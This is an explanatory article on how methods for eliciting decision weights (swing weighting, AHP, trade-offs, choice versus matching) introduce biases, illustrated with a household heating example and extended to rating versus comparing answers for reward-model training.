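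- Cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000 was worth as much as cutting the commute from 15 to 5 km.
- Cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,200 was worth as much as bringing the shops from 500 to 100 metres away.
- Cutting the commute from 15 to 10 km was also worth as much as bringing the shops closer.

On participant 64's own scaled scores, the €300 cut was worth a quarter of the full swing in rent, and the 5 km were worth half of the full swing in the commute. The shops should therefore weigh a quarter as much as rent and half as much as the commute. The commute should then weigh half as much as rent, but the first answer implies that it weighs only 0.42 times as much. The weights for rent, commute and shops are 0.600, 0.250 and 0.150 with rent as the reference, and 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143 with the shops as the reference.

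Sun and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by generating sets of five random apartments and ranking them with each person's weights. No apartment in a set was better than another in every way. They repeated this 100 times and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau averaged 0.69 between the two versions, which corresponds to one or two of the ten pairs of apartments changing order.

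Nobody answered the same question twice, so part of that disagreement may be the ordinary inconsistency found in repeat tests. Random error doesn't easily explain why the weights tended to shift in the predicted direction, but a habit other than anchoring on the worst level might. Suppose the scales are linear and somebody answers every question with the halfway point. Her weights are (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) when the most important objective is the reference and (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) when the least important one is, so the middle objective again gains weight in the second version.

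An experimenter could separate the two explanations by starting some people at the best level and letting them work down. In the apartment experiment, Sun and colleagues varied only the reference objective. They had varied the starting point in an earlier experiment about the halfway questions that analysts use to draw scaled scores, and found that the starting point biased the answers.

### Is the compromise less biased?

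The last row of the apartment table comes from the best-worst trade-off method, a proposed remedy that uses both references and fits the weights as the best-worst method does. Sun and colleagues relate it to "consider the opposite", an established technique in which people think of reasons why an anchor might be wrong. They expect the two opposite errors to cancel out, and conclude from the in-between weights that the method reduces the bias.

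But they calculated those weights from the same three answers, which largely guaranteed a result between the two versions. They point out that with three objectives, the least important one must get exactly the same weight as in the version that uses it as the reference. The experiment therefore shows that the method produces a compromise, but not that the compromise is closer to what people want.

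Ana's case shows how the two can come apart. Suppose she also stops a fifth short when she compares cost with air quality, as she presumably would if anchoring is the cause. Her weights are then:

| | Cost | Comfort | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Cost as reference | 0.652 | 0.261 | 0.087 |
| Air quality as reference | 0.612 | 0.306 | 0.082 |
| Both | 0.634 | 0.284 | 0.082 |

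Both versions give cost too much weight and air quality too little, so the compromise does too. It is better than using only cost as the reference, but worse than using only air quality. The errors would cancel only if the true weights lay between those from the two versions, and the apartment data don't show that they do.

The full procedure also includes a step that may be more useful, a consistency check after which people can revise their answers. The researchers left it out because of experimental constraints, so participant 64 never had the chance to notice that the three answers conflicted.

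### Ten points or a hundred

SMART starts from an explicit score of 10 and swing weighting from 100, and these scores could also act as anchors. Rezaei and colleagues compared both methods with the best-worst method, which uses ratings from 1 to 9 instead of trade-offs. They asked 146 students in Tehran who were familiar with such methods to weight cost, time, environmental friendliness and comfort for a journey across the city by rapid bus, ordinary bus, taxi or metro. The table gives averages for the 84 students who named the same most and least important objectives under all three methods.

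| Method | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 0.367 | 0.119 |
| SMART | 0.425 | 0.065 |
| Best-worst method | 0.555 | 0.061 |

The researchers argue that both starting points make weights too even. People who start at 10 don't go high enough for the important objectives, and people who start at 100 don't go low enough for the unimportant ones, so the ratios between the scores shrink in both cases. An earlier experiment by Rezaei, which used quantities with known true values, gives some independent support. Both methods overstated the small quantities and understated the large ones. Rezaei and colleagues infer that the best-worst method, which gives the least even weights, is also the least biased.

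The best-worst method's weight of 0.555 for the top objective doesn't show that two opposite anchors cancel out. If they did, one might expect a weight between the SMART and swing results, but 0.555 is well above both. A simpler explanation is the 1-to-9 scale, which the best-worst method shares with AHP. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's job-seekers gave much steeper weights on that scale than on others. If the students' true average for the top objective was 0.45, SMART came closest. Rezaei and colleagues concede that the best-worst method might give the important objectives too much weight, since nobody knows the true weights.

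The same objection applies to research on equalising bias, the tendency to give different objectives similar weights. In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021) compared five methods, also with 146 students and a choice of public transport. They found less of this bias in AHP and the best-worst method than in SMART, swing weighting and point allocation. But giving objectives similar weights is a mistake only if the person doesn't value them similarly. A scale that spread everyone's weights further apart would score well on this test whether or not it made the weights more accurate.

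### What should happen when a range changes?

Ranges are easier to study because there is a right answer, at least relative to what the person said before. Suppose an objective's range becomes r times as wide, its scaled score is linear, and the person's preferences stay the same. The full swing in that objective is now worth r·w_i on the old scale, while the other swings are still worth what they were. Dividing by the new total gives

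w_i′ = r·w_i / (r·w_i + Σ_{j≠i} w_j),

and each of the other weights becomes w_j divided by the same total.

If the installer halves Ana's cost range, so that it runs from €120 to €90, her weight on cost becomes 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1), or about 0.43. Comfort also gets 0.43 and air quality gets 0.14. Cost and comfort should have equal weights because she would pay €30 a month for the full swing in comfort, and €30 is now the full swing in the bill. Her old weights would now imply that she would pay only €15 a month for that swing in comfort.

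The formula goes back at least to *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978), which derived a version that also covers curved scales. In that version, r is the ratio of the two swings' values instead of their widths. If the first €30 off the bill gave Ana 70% of the value of the whole €60, r would be 0.7.

Failing to adjust the weights when a range changes can change which policy wins. Suppose the installer widens the cost range to run from €150 to €30 without changing the four policies. The energy-saving policy E still costs €60, but its cost score falls from 1.0 to 0.75. The score of K, the policy that keeps the rooms warm, rises from 0.2 to 0.35. Ana's weights should now be about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and E still wins easily with those weights. If she repeats her old weights, K comes first with 0.535 to E's 0.520, and she would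 pay €48 a month more because the cost scale changed.

### How far do people adjust?

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 24 students to use SMART to weight six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a liquefied natural gas plant. They told the students to take the ranges into account, then changed one range in each problem and asked for the weights again. Four students could not follow the instructions, and the other 20 gave 40 revised weights. Of these, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and 5 didn't move. Only one of the 40 was correct. Even so, the students' revised weights gave a different best option from the correct weights in only 3 of the 40 cases.

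The correct changes were often small enough for random error to hide them, so the experimenters tried a much simpler problem. They described three cars that differed in weight and in fuel economy, which ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon, and stated their own weights of 0.667 for fuel economy and 0.333 for the car's weight. Then they imagined an invention that doubled every car's fuel economy. This doubles the range of fuel economy, so the weights should become 0.8 and 0.2. Of 34 students, 24 said that the weights should stay the same, and 5 gave the right answer. The experimenters told another group that the weights ought to change, and about two thirds of that group's usable answers changed them in the wrong direction.

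The second group may have had a good reason for their answers. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A driver who thinks about fuel bills would therefore be right to give fuel economy less weight after the invention. The instructions excluded this reasoning by fixing the experimenters' own values, but some students may have used it anyway.

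Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured how fully people adjust their weights when a range changes. The range sensitivity index they used converts each weight w into the ratio w/(1 − w) and divides the change in that ratio by the change that theory requires. A person who adjusts fully scores 1, and one who ignores the range scores 0. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists their results as ranging from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34, but also writes that people typically made half the adjustment that theory required. With a score of 0.34, Ana would lower her weight on cost from 0.60 to 0.55 when the cost range is halved, although theory requires her to lower it to 0.43.

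The size of the bias depends heavily on the method. Von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller bias when they inferred weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly. The next table uses Monat's figures for the experiments in Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* and adds what each index would mean for Ana.

| Method | Index | Ana's weight on cost after halving |
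|---|---|---|
| Direct importance rating | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Trade-off method | 0.63–0.78 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Correct adjustment | 1.00 | 0.43 |

This is good evidence against asking people directly how important each objective is, at least for a controller whose ranges may change. It also raises some doubt about swing weighting, because people make only about 60% of the adjustment they should, even though the question includes the range.

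Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment seems to suggest the opposite, because displaying the ranges made no clear difference to the AHP weights. Pöyhönen attributes this partly to the design. The participants had chosen and rated the jobs themselves, so they probably knew the ranges already. The experimenters also never changed a range, so the result can't show whether the weights would have changed in response.

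### The range people have in mind

One explanation for these results is that people already have their own range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that someone who calls price important is thinking of a plausible set of prices, and has no reason to change her mind when an analyst adds or removes an option. Six experiments by Beattie and Baron, which Monat describes, fit this idea. Five found no sensitivity to the range. The range mattered a good deal in the other, which used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not relate to anything they knew.

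Monat therefore proposes changing the scale rather than trying to change how people give weights. He asks people for the best and worst levels they know of or can imagine, uses those as the ends of a global scale, and combines it with ordinary importance ratings. In his example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing between three cars priced from $15,900 to $16,100. On a scale that covers only those $200, the cheapest car scores highest, although the most expensive one is better in every other respect. If the buyer adjusts with an index of 0.62, the weight on price falls to 0.51 and the cheapest car still scores highest, by 5.07 points to 4.94. The result reverses only when the weight on price falls below 0.5, which requires an index of about 0.63.

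He then tested the idea on 42 students and staff at his institute, using similar cars priced at around $23,000. A Saturn cost $100 more than a Cavalier, got one more mile per gallon and scored one point higher for style. Swing weights with narrow scales ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn for 14% of people, while importance ratings with global scales did so for nobody. In a similar test with televisions, the supposedly inferior set ranked higher for 23% of people under swing weights, and again for nobody under global scales.

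A buyer who would rather keep the $100 has made no mistake, although Monat treats these rankings as errors. The test also favoured his method, because on a typical participant's scale of $31,000 to $18,000, a $100 difference is worth 0.08 points out of ten, and the Cavalier could have come out ahead only under extreme weights. A more basic problem is that importance ratings fit a global scale only if people had its end points in mind when they gave them. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the others. Monat replies that those ranges were really local, and leaves to future work whether people have stable global scales in mind at all.

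Another remedy is to recalculate the weights. If Ana gave her weights for a stated range and the installer later changes it, he can apply the formula himself instead of asking her again. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe a nuclear waste study in which the analysts did this, because the experts had given weights for ranges that were often much wider than the differences between the actual sites. The calculation preserves the trade-offs that the first answers implied, so if the experts had ignored the ranges, it would preserve that mistake too.

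### Dividing an objective into parts

Suppose the installer splits comfort into two objectives, hours that are too cold and hours that are too hot. Ana's total weight for comfort should stay the same, since the two parts together cover the same swing. But people tend to give an objective more total weight when it is split, an effect called splitting bias. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt were among the first to report it, in 1988.

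Spacing scores evenly is enough to give an objective more total weight when it is split into parts. When Ana went down in steps of ten in swing weighting, comfort got a third of the weight. If she does the same after comfort is split into cold and heat, she gives cost 100, cold 90, heat 80 and air quality 70, and cold and heat together get half. Any tendency towards equal weights has a similar effect, because an objective with more parts gets more shares.

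Pöyhönen describes an experiment with two main objectives, one divided into two parts and the other into four. When participants compared the two main objectives directly, the one with four parts received an average weight of 0.47. When they weighted all six parts instead, the weights of its four parts added up to an average of 0.64. Equal weights on all six parts would have given it 0.67.

The people behind these averages differed widely. One was almost perfectly consistent, giving the same objective 0.77 when weighting it directly and 0.79 as the sum of its parts. For others, dividing an objective into parts could raise or lower its weight. Pöyhönen therefore criticises the earlier studies for drawing conclusions about individuals from the averages of large groups. Her own results still show the bias in individuals, but its direction depends on the person and on how the objectives are arranged.

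Her explanation is that people use numbers mainly to express a ranking, and the analyst then scales the weights to sum to 1, so every new objective takes weight from the existing ones. A method can also reduce people's answers to a ranking. SMARTER does this, so dividing an objective distorts the weights even if the respondent is perfectly consistent. Suppose Ana's true weights are 0.18 for cold and 0.12 for heat, which add up to her old 0.30 for comfort. Before the division, SMARTER gives comfort 0.28. Afterwards, cold and heat rank second and third out of four, and SMARTER gives them a total of 0.42.

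Splitting an objective can also reduce its total weight. If the installer splits cost into energy at 0.55 and maintenance at 0.05, those parts rank first and last, and the total SMARTER weight for cost falls from 0.61 to 0.58.

### Weighting groups first

Analysts with many objectives usually arrange them in a tree. They ask for the weights of the main groups, then for the weights within each group, and multiply the two. A group such as comfort then can't gain weight just because it has more parts, since the respondent has already set the group's total weight.

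The way objectives are grouped affects their weights. Someone who answers "equally important" to every question gives cost, comfort and air quality a third each if she weights them side by side. If the installer groups comfort and air quality under "indoor climate", the same answers give cost a half and the other two a quarter each. In the tree that Rezaei and colleagues used in Tehran, cost stood alone, while waiting time was one of three parts of time. A person who answered "equal" throughout would give cost a weight of 0.25 and waiting time 0.08.

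This casts doubt on the finding that hierarchies reduced equalising bias in all five methods. A tree with branches of different sizes will produce unequal weights from equal answers. Even in a balanced tree, multiplying the weights from each level exaggerates small differences. Someone who divides the weight 60 to 40 at both levels gets a largest weight of 0.36 and a smallest of 0.16, a ratio of 2.25, although each answer had a ratio of only 1.5. Less equal weights therefore do not necessarily mean that the respondent thought harder about them.

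Huang and Brunelli (2026), in *Pivot-Linked Elicitation*, list further problems with this procedure. Groups such as "economy" and "environment" are too abstract for anyone to state precisely how much of one would make up for a loss in the other, and an expert who tries is in effect taking a political position. The result is also very sensitive to that answer, since changing one comparison between groups from 1 to 2 on the AHP scale doubles the weight of everything in one group relative to everything in the other. Nobody compares objectives from different groups directly. The practice is still common. In a sample of nine recent studies that used best-worst methods with more than ten criteria, eight had a hierarchy.

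Their alternative keeps the groups but drops the comparisons between them. The analyst picks a few concrete objectives in each group, typically the most and the least important, and asks people to compare these across groups. A single calculation then fits all the answers. For a larger version of the household's problem, Ana might compare the monthly bill with cold bedrooms, and would never have to say whether "finances" matter more than "wellbeing". Huang and Brunelli illustrate the method on two published cases. An experiment in which people weight the same objectives under several groupings would show whether the method also makes the weights depend less on the tree.

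### Do these biases occur in real decisions?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and online participants who had nothing at stake. In *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000) were surprised to find no reports of such biases from real applications. Pöyhönen's explanation is that analysts on real projects don't check for them, because that would mean asking busy people to weight the same objectives again with a different tree or range.

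In 2018, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert compared many published applications to environmental and energy decisions. Such comparisons are hard to interpret, since analysts may divide an objective into more parts because it matters a great deal to the people involved. That objective would then receive more weight even if nobody was biased. An experimenter can rule this out by giving the same people the same objectives arranged in two ways.

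Biases may be smaller when an analyst discusses the weights with the decision makers. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that people who understood the method better and knew about the biases were less prone to them, although Pöyhönen describes the experiments as very preliminary because the groups were small. She warns that the laboratory results apply most directly to surveys, in which people weight objectives on paper and nobody discusses the answers with them. Ana would be in this situation if the installer emailed her a form.

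If he visits her instead, he can run the kind of check Pöyhönen recommends. He would ask her to weight comfort as a whole, then cold and heat separately, and show her the first weight and the sum of the other two. If these are 0.33 and 0.50, he can ask how much she would pay for a house that is never too cold or too hot.

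## Why do choosing, rating and matching reveal different priorities?

Round numbers, starting points and ranges all affect the scores people give, so the installer might not want to ask for them. He could show Ana two policies and ask which one she would rather have, which decision researchers call choice. Or he could leave one figure blank and ask her to fill it in so that she likes both policies equally, which they call matching. The two methods should agree, so if Ana's answer in matching is that warm rooms are worth €30 a month to her, she should reject them at €40 when given a choice.

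Procedure invariance is the assumption that logically equivalent questions like these reveal the same preferences. If it fails, a weight vector derived from a person's answers to one kind of question may poorly predict her answers to another. Psychologists have documented such failures since around 1970, and many are regular enough that one can predict which objective will get more weight.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

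The best-known example involves gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of hypothetical bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

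The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who would rather play the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

In one of two further experiments, students named the highest price they would pay for a bet. In the other, 14 students played for real money, made every decision three times and heard their earlier answers before the final round. The percentages below come from the shares of responses that Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

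| | Selling, imaginary | Buying, imaginary | Selling, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Put a higher price on the safer bet | 12% | 39% | 30% |
| Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safer bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Priced the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot | 6% | 27% | 11% |

Selling prices produced more reversals because people asked too much for the long shots. On average, they asked $3.56 more than these bets were worth when selling, but offered 4 cents less when buying. They had less scope to overprice the safer bets, because nobody is likely to ask much more than $4 for a bet that can't pay more than $4.

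The buying experiment used 49 pairs of bets, enough to show which features of a bet affected choices and which affected prices. Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safer bet did. The size of the loss made no such difference to their prices. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, more students offered a higher price for the long shot (a correlation of 0.55), but about as many chose the safer bet (a correlation of −0.03). Among these bets, then, the prize had a large weight in pricing and almost none in choosing.

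The economists Grether and Plott suspected that the psychologists' experiments were flawed. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible explanations, such as weak incentives and confused participants, and designed new experiments to rule them out. Participants who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without incentives and 70% of the time with real payments. Money clearly did not remove the reversals, though theorists have since questioned whether this measure can show that it made them worse.

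### Lives saved and money spent

Bets involve chance, which most of the household's decisions do not. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), found a failure of procedure invariance in plain trade-offs between two objectives. One of their problems said that about 600 people died each year in traffic accidents in Israel, and described two programmes for reducing that number:

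| Programme | Expected casualties a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

When participants had to choose, 67% picked X. Other participants saw the same table with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million for the cost of X, for example, must prefer Y when X costs $55 million, its actual cost. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X.

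Programme X costs $43 million more than Y and saves 70 more lives, or about $614,000 per additional life saved. Most people who chose between the programmes accepted that price, while almost everyone who did the matching task rejected it.

To turn such answers into weights, suppose casualties range from 600 at worst to 500 at best, and cost from $60 million to $10 million. Programme X then scores 1.0 on casualties and 0.1 on cost, while Y scores 0.3 and 0.96. A person who chooses X must have

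w_casualties × (1.0 − 0.3) > w_cost × (0.96 − 0.1),

so her weight on casualties is more than 0.55. Suppose the same person fills in $40 million in the matching task. At that cost X would score 0.4 on cost, and since she now likes both programmes equally,

w_casualties × (1.0 − 0.3) = w_cost × (0.96 − 0.4).

Her weights are now 0.44 for casualties and 0.56 for cost. No single weight vector fits both answers, and the objective with the larger weight differs between the two tasks.

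### Weights that depend on the task

Tversky and colleagues proposed a model, contingent weighting, that gives the person a different set of weights for each task. If F and G are the scaled scores on two objectives, the value of option x in task t is

V_t(x) = α_t F(x) + β_t G(x),

where t is either choice or matching. The scaled scores stay the same, and only the ratio α_t/β_t changes. In the example it is above 1.23 in choice and 0.8 in matching.

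The prominence hypothesis predicts that the objective people consider more important gets relatively more weight in choice than in matching. Tversky and colleagues attribute this to the kind of answer each task requires. A choice is qualitative, and picking the option that is better on the most important objective is easy to do and to justify. Matching requires a quantity, so people have to think about how much of one objective is worth how much of the other. Tversky and colleagues found the same pattern in other problems, including a choice between job candidates.

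The effect could change what the household's controller does. Suppose Ana's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 describe her choices, and that matching halves the weight of cost relative to the other two objectives. Her matching weights would be 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, and the installer would calculate that she prefers K, the policy that keeps the rooms warm, to the energy-saving policy E, by 0.55 to 0.53. But if he showed her both policies, she would pick E.

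This is also a reason for caution about weights inferred from choices. If Ana always picks the cheaper of two policies, and some pairs differ only slightly in cost, the statistical fit will push her weight on cost towards 1. She might still name a large amount if someone asked how much she would pay for comfort.

The trade-off method can be a matching task or a series of choices. It is matching if the respondent fills in the number herself. When the installer raised Ana's bill step by step and asked each time which option she preferred, she was making choices. The prominence hypothesis gives no clear prediction for this mixture of matching and choice, so two analysts who both report using "the trade-off method" may get different weights.

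### The unit of the answer

Prominence does not explain why people put such high prices on long shots, so psychologists usually turn to scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same unit as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, but probabilities are not. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, whereas a choice has no natural starting point. Eye-tracking gives some support, because people look more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when bidding.

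If scale compatibility also affects matching, the weights depend on which figure the analyst leaves blank. Someone who fills in a missing cost would give cost more weight than someone who fills in a missing number of casualties. Pricing out, where every answer is in money, should give cost more weight than other methods do. This may be one reason its weights differed from those of every other method in the nuclear waste experiment.

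Scale compatibility could also explain the apartment experiment by Sun and colleagues, who attributed their results to anchoring. Both theories predict that the commute will weigh less when people answer with an amount of rent than when they answer with a length of commute. Their predictions differ if people start from the best level and work down. In that case, anchoring predicts that the objective people answer with will lose weight, while scale compatibility predicts that it will still gain weight.

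### One option at a time

Whether a questionnaire presents policies side by side or one at a time can also reverse a preference. In Christopher Hsee's best-known example, from 1996, one second-hand music dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both were willing to pay an average of $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger one, while people who saw only one were willing to pay $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger.

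According to Hsee, this happens because some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see the dictionaries side by side, they can compare the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

Air quality in the household is a similar case. Policy E results in a €60 bill and 1,320 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Ben knows what €60 means but probably doesn't know whether 1,320 is high, so if he rates E by itself, he is likely to focus on the bill. The carbon dioxide figure looks bad when he sees it next to policy V's 600. Neither presentation is obviously better, because seeing the policies side by side supplies missing information but can also draw attention to a difference Ben would never notice in the house.

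### Error, payment and experience

Random error alone can't explain all these results. Somebody who finds two bets almost equally good could choose one and price the other higher by accident. But random error can only pull a majority towards half unless people misreport their preferences more often than they report them correctly, so it can't reduce support for programme X from 67% to 4%. The students who reversed were also not obviously indifferent. Students who chose the safer bet rated the strength of that preference at 3.10 on a scale of 1 to 4 if they then reversed, and at 3.06 if they did not.

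Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested whether random variation in preferences could explain reversals, using a very general model. They found a high degree of regularity within choices and within valuations, but the two tasks seemed to involve very different thinking. Error may still contribute, and Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by the response mode and random choice together. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, examine people who choose at random on purpose because they can't make up their minds. Participants could pay a small cost to select a specific option, which someone without a definite preference has little reason to do.

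Another objection is that the odd prices might come from the way experimenters pay people. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's real-money experiment, a roulette wheel determined an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the experimenter paid the offer, and otherwise the student played the bet. Under this scheme, people who maximise expected utility, as the standard economic model of choice under risk assumes, do best by naming their true value for the bet. Karni and Safra pointed out in 1987 that other people may do better by naming a different price.

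Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman answered this in 1990 with a scheme that used the prices only to rank the bets, and the reversals persisted. To find the source of the inconsistency, they also had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash. Suppose somebody chose the safer bet but priced it at $4 and the long shot at $7. If she then took $5 over the long shot, her price of $7 had been too high. About two thirds of the reversals came purely from overpricing the long shot. A tenth came from intransitive choices, in which a person prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to the cash and the cash to the safer bet. Other experimenters have since found intransitivity to be more common. In any case, payment schemes can't explain the traffic problem, where no money depended on the answers.

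Experience has a larger effect. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) compared individual decisions with markets in which participants repeated their decisions and got feedback. Reversals appeared at first but became less common after several rounds of an auction. People may have learned to report what they wanted all along. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) offered another interpretation, that bidders move towards the prices they saw in earlier rounds, so they would become consistent because the market gave everyone similar numbers. Whichever interpretation is right, Ana won't get this practice, because she sets her heating weights once and nobody trades against her mistakes.

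Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992) accept that the task changes people's preferences but reject contingent weighting as the reason. In three experiments, participants judged bets by rating their attractiveness and by naming buying prices, and the results did not fit a model in which only the weights change. They propose instead that the task changes how people combine a bet's probability and prize. Someone might add the two when rating a bet but multiply them when pricing it. This would be a bigger problem for a designer than shifting weights, because no weighted sum can describe a person who multiplies.

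### Rating and ranking a language model's answers

Companies that train language models also have to decide how to ask people for judgements. An annotator, someone paid to judge the model's answers, can rate each one on a scale or say which of two answers is better. The companies then use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score new answers.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared rating with choosing, using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People rated answers from 1 to 7 and separately said which of two answers they preferred, or that the two were equal. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the ratings implied a different result from the direct comparison. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the annotator, the figure was 59.4%.

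These percentages exaggerate how often preferences reversed. If somebody rated both answers 6 but preferred one when she saw them together, the researchers counted a disagreement, although the seven-point scale may have been too coarse to show her preference. People also disagreed with each other within a single format. One annotator's comparison matched the majority view of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called the answers equal. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistent the same person is by having participants compare the same pairs of answers in two sessions. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

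Bansal and colleagues do have evidence of a difference beyond noise. Their annotators gave higher ratings to very detailed answers, but preferred accuracy when comparing two answers. Hsee's account may explain this, since an error is easier to notice when the answer next to it contradicts it. The format also affected which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained system's win rate was 11.2 percentage points above Alpaca's, and the rating-trained system's was 5.3 points above it. When people rated answers instead, the comparison-trained system led Alpaca by 4 points and the rating-trained system by 5. That one-point difference is small, but a developer who trains and tests with the same format could easily think a model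 is better when it was only trained in the format used to test it.

The comparison is cleaner when the same people judge the same items in both formats. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique, both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. Agreement among the experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means that all experts rank the paintings identically. The gap tended to be larger for subjective aspects such as artistic conception, and it remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements in each format.

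Experts use the rating scale differently, so one expert's 3 may be another's 4. Higher agreement in comparisons does not prove that comparisons are closer to what the experts value. If the prominence hypothesis applies here, experts could agree partly because they all rely on the same obvious feature. Comparisons also give no absolute level, so Zhao and colleagues take the order of the paintings from the comparisons and set the scale using ratings on which the experts agreed.

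Collecting more judgements does not necessarily solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent annotators were biased in a particular direction. Removing them changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Developers can't avoid the problem by replacing people with language models either. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a preregistered experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bets like those from 1971. The models made choices and named selling prices in separate sessions. Their choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In most disagreements, the model chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, the same pattern the students showed. The models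 may have learned this pattern from human text, including descriptions of the original experiments.

### Training people to fit the formula

If people's answers don't fit the formula that an algorithm assumes, a designer can change the formula or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants watched pairs of short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid and said which clip they preferred. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these values before they compared the clips.

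A person choosing between two driving clips can sensibly compare them in more than one way. Suppose one vehicle collects two coins while driving away from the goal, and another drives straight towards the goal but has not reached it when the clip ends. A person who compares partial return, the total points earned within the clip, prefers the vehicle with the coins. A person who compares regret, how far each vehicle's driving departs from the best possible, prefers the other. An algorithm that learns point values from these choices can get them wrong if it assumes the wrong method of comparison.

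Showing people the partial return or the regret of each clip moved their answers towards that formula, even though nobody told them to use it. Training them to calculate it also worked, with ten people in each group. The training carried over to a different game for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people out. After training in partial return on the original game, people followed the formula more closely, but the algorithm did comparatively poorly at learning good behaviour from their answers.

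The researchers could check what the algorithm learned because they had set the point values themselves. The installer has no such values to compare with Ana's answers. If he trained her to answer as a weighted sum requires, her answers would fit his formula better but might not come closer to what she wants.

Changing only the question would be far easier than training, but its effects were small. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and each of the other groups was asked one of the questions below. In the version with tunnels, some squares sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers also tested a third formula in this version, expected return, which adds the points in the clip to the points expected from where it ends.

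| Game | Question | Intended formula | Shift towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small but statistically significant |
| Standard | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant |
| With tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant |
| With tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Expected return | Not significant |

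Only the question about which path people would prefer to start with had a significant effect, and it moved their answers towards regret, which the researchers had not intended. Each group had only nine or ten people, so this result is weak evidence, and the study could easily have missed a real effect of the other wordings.

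## Does a person have one true set of weights, and what should be done when methods disagree?

Suppose swing weighting gives Ana weights of 0.43 for cost, 0.43 for comfort and 0.14 for air quality, while AHP gives her 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. Under the first set her best policy is K, which keeps the rooms warm, and under the second it is E, which saves energy. Whether the installer should pick one set, average the two or ask Ana again depends on what he thinks the weights measure.

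### Four accounts of inconsistent answers

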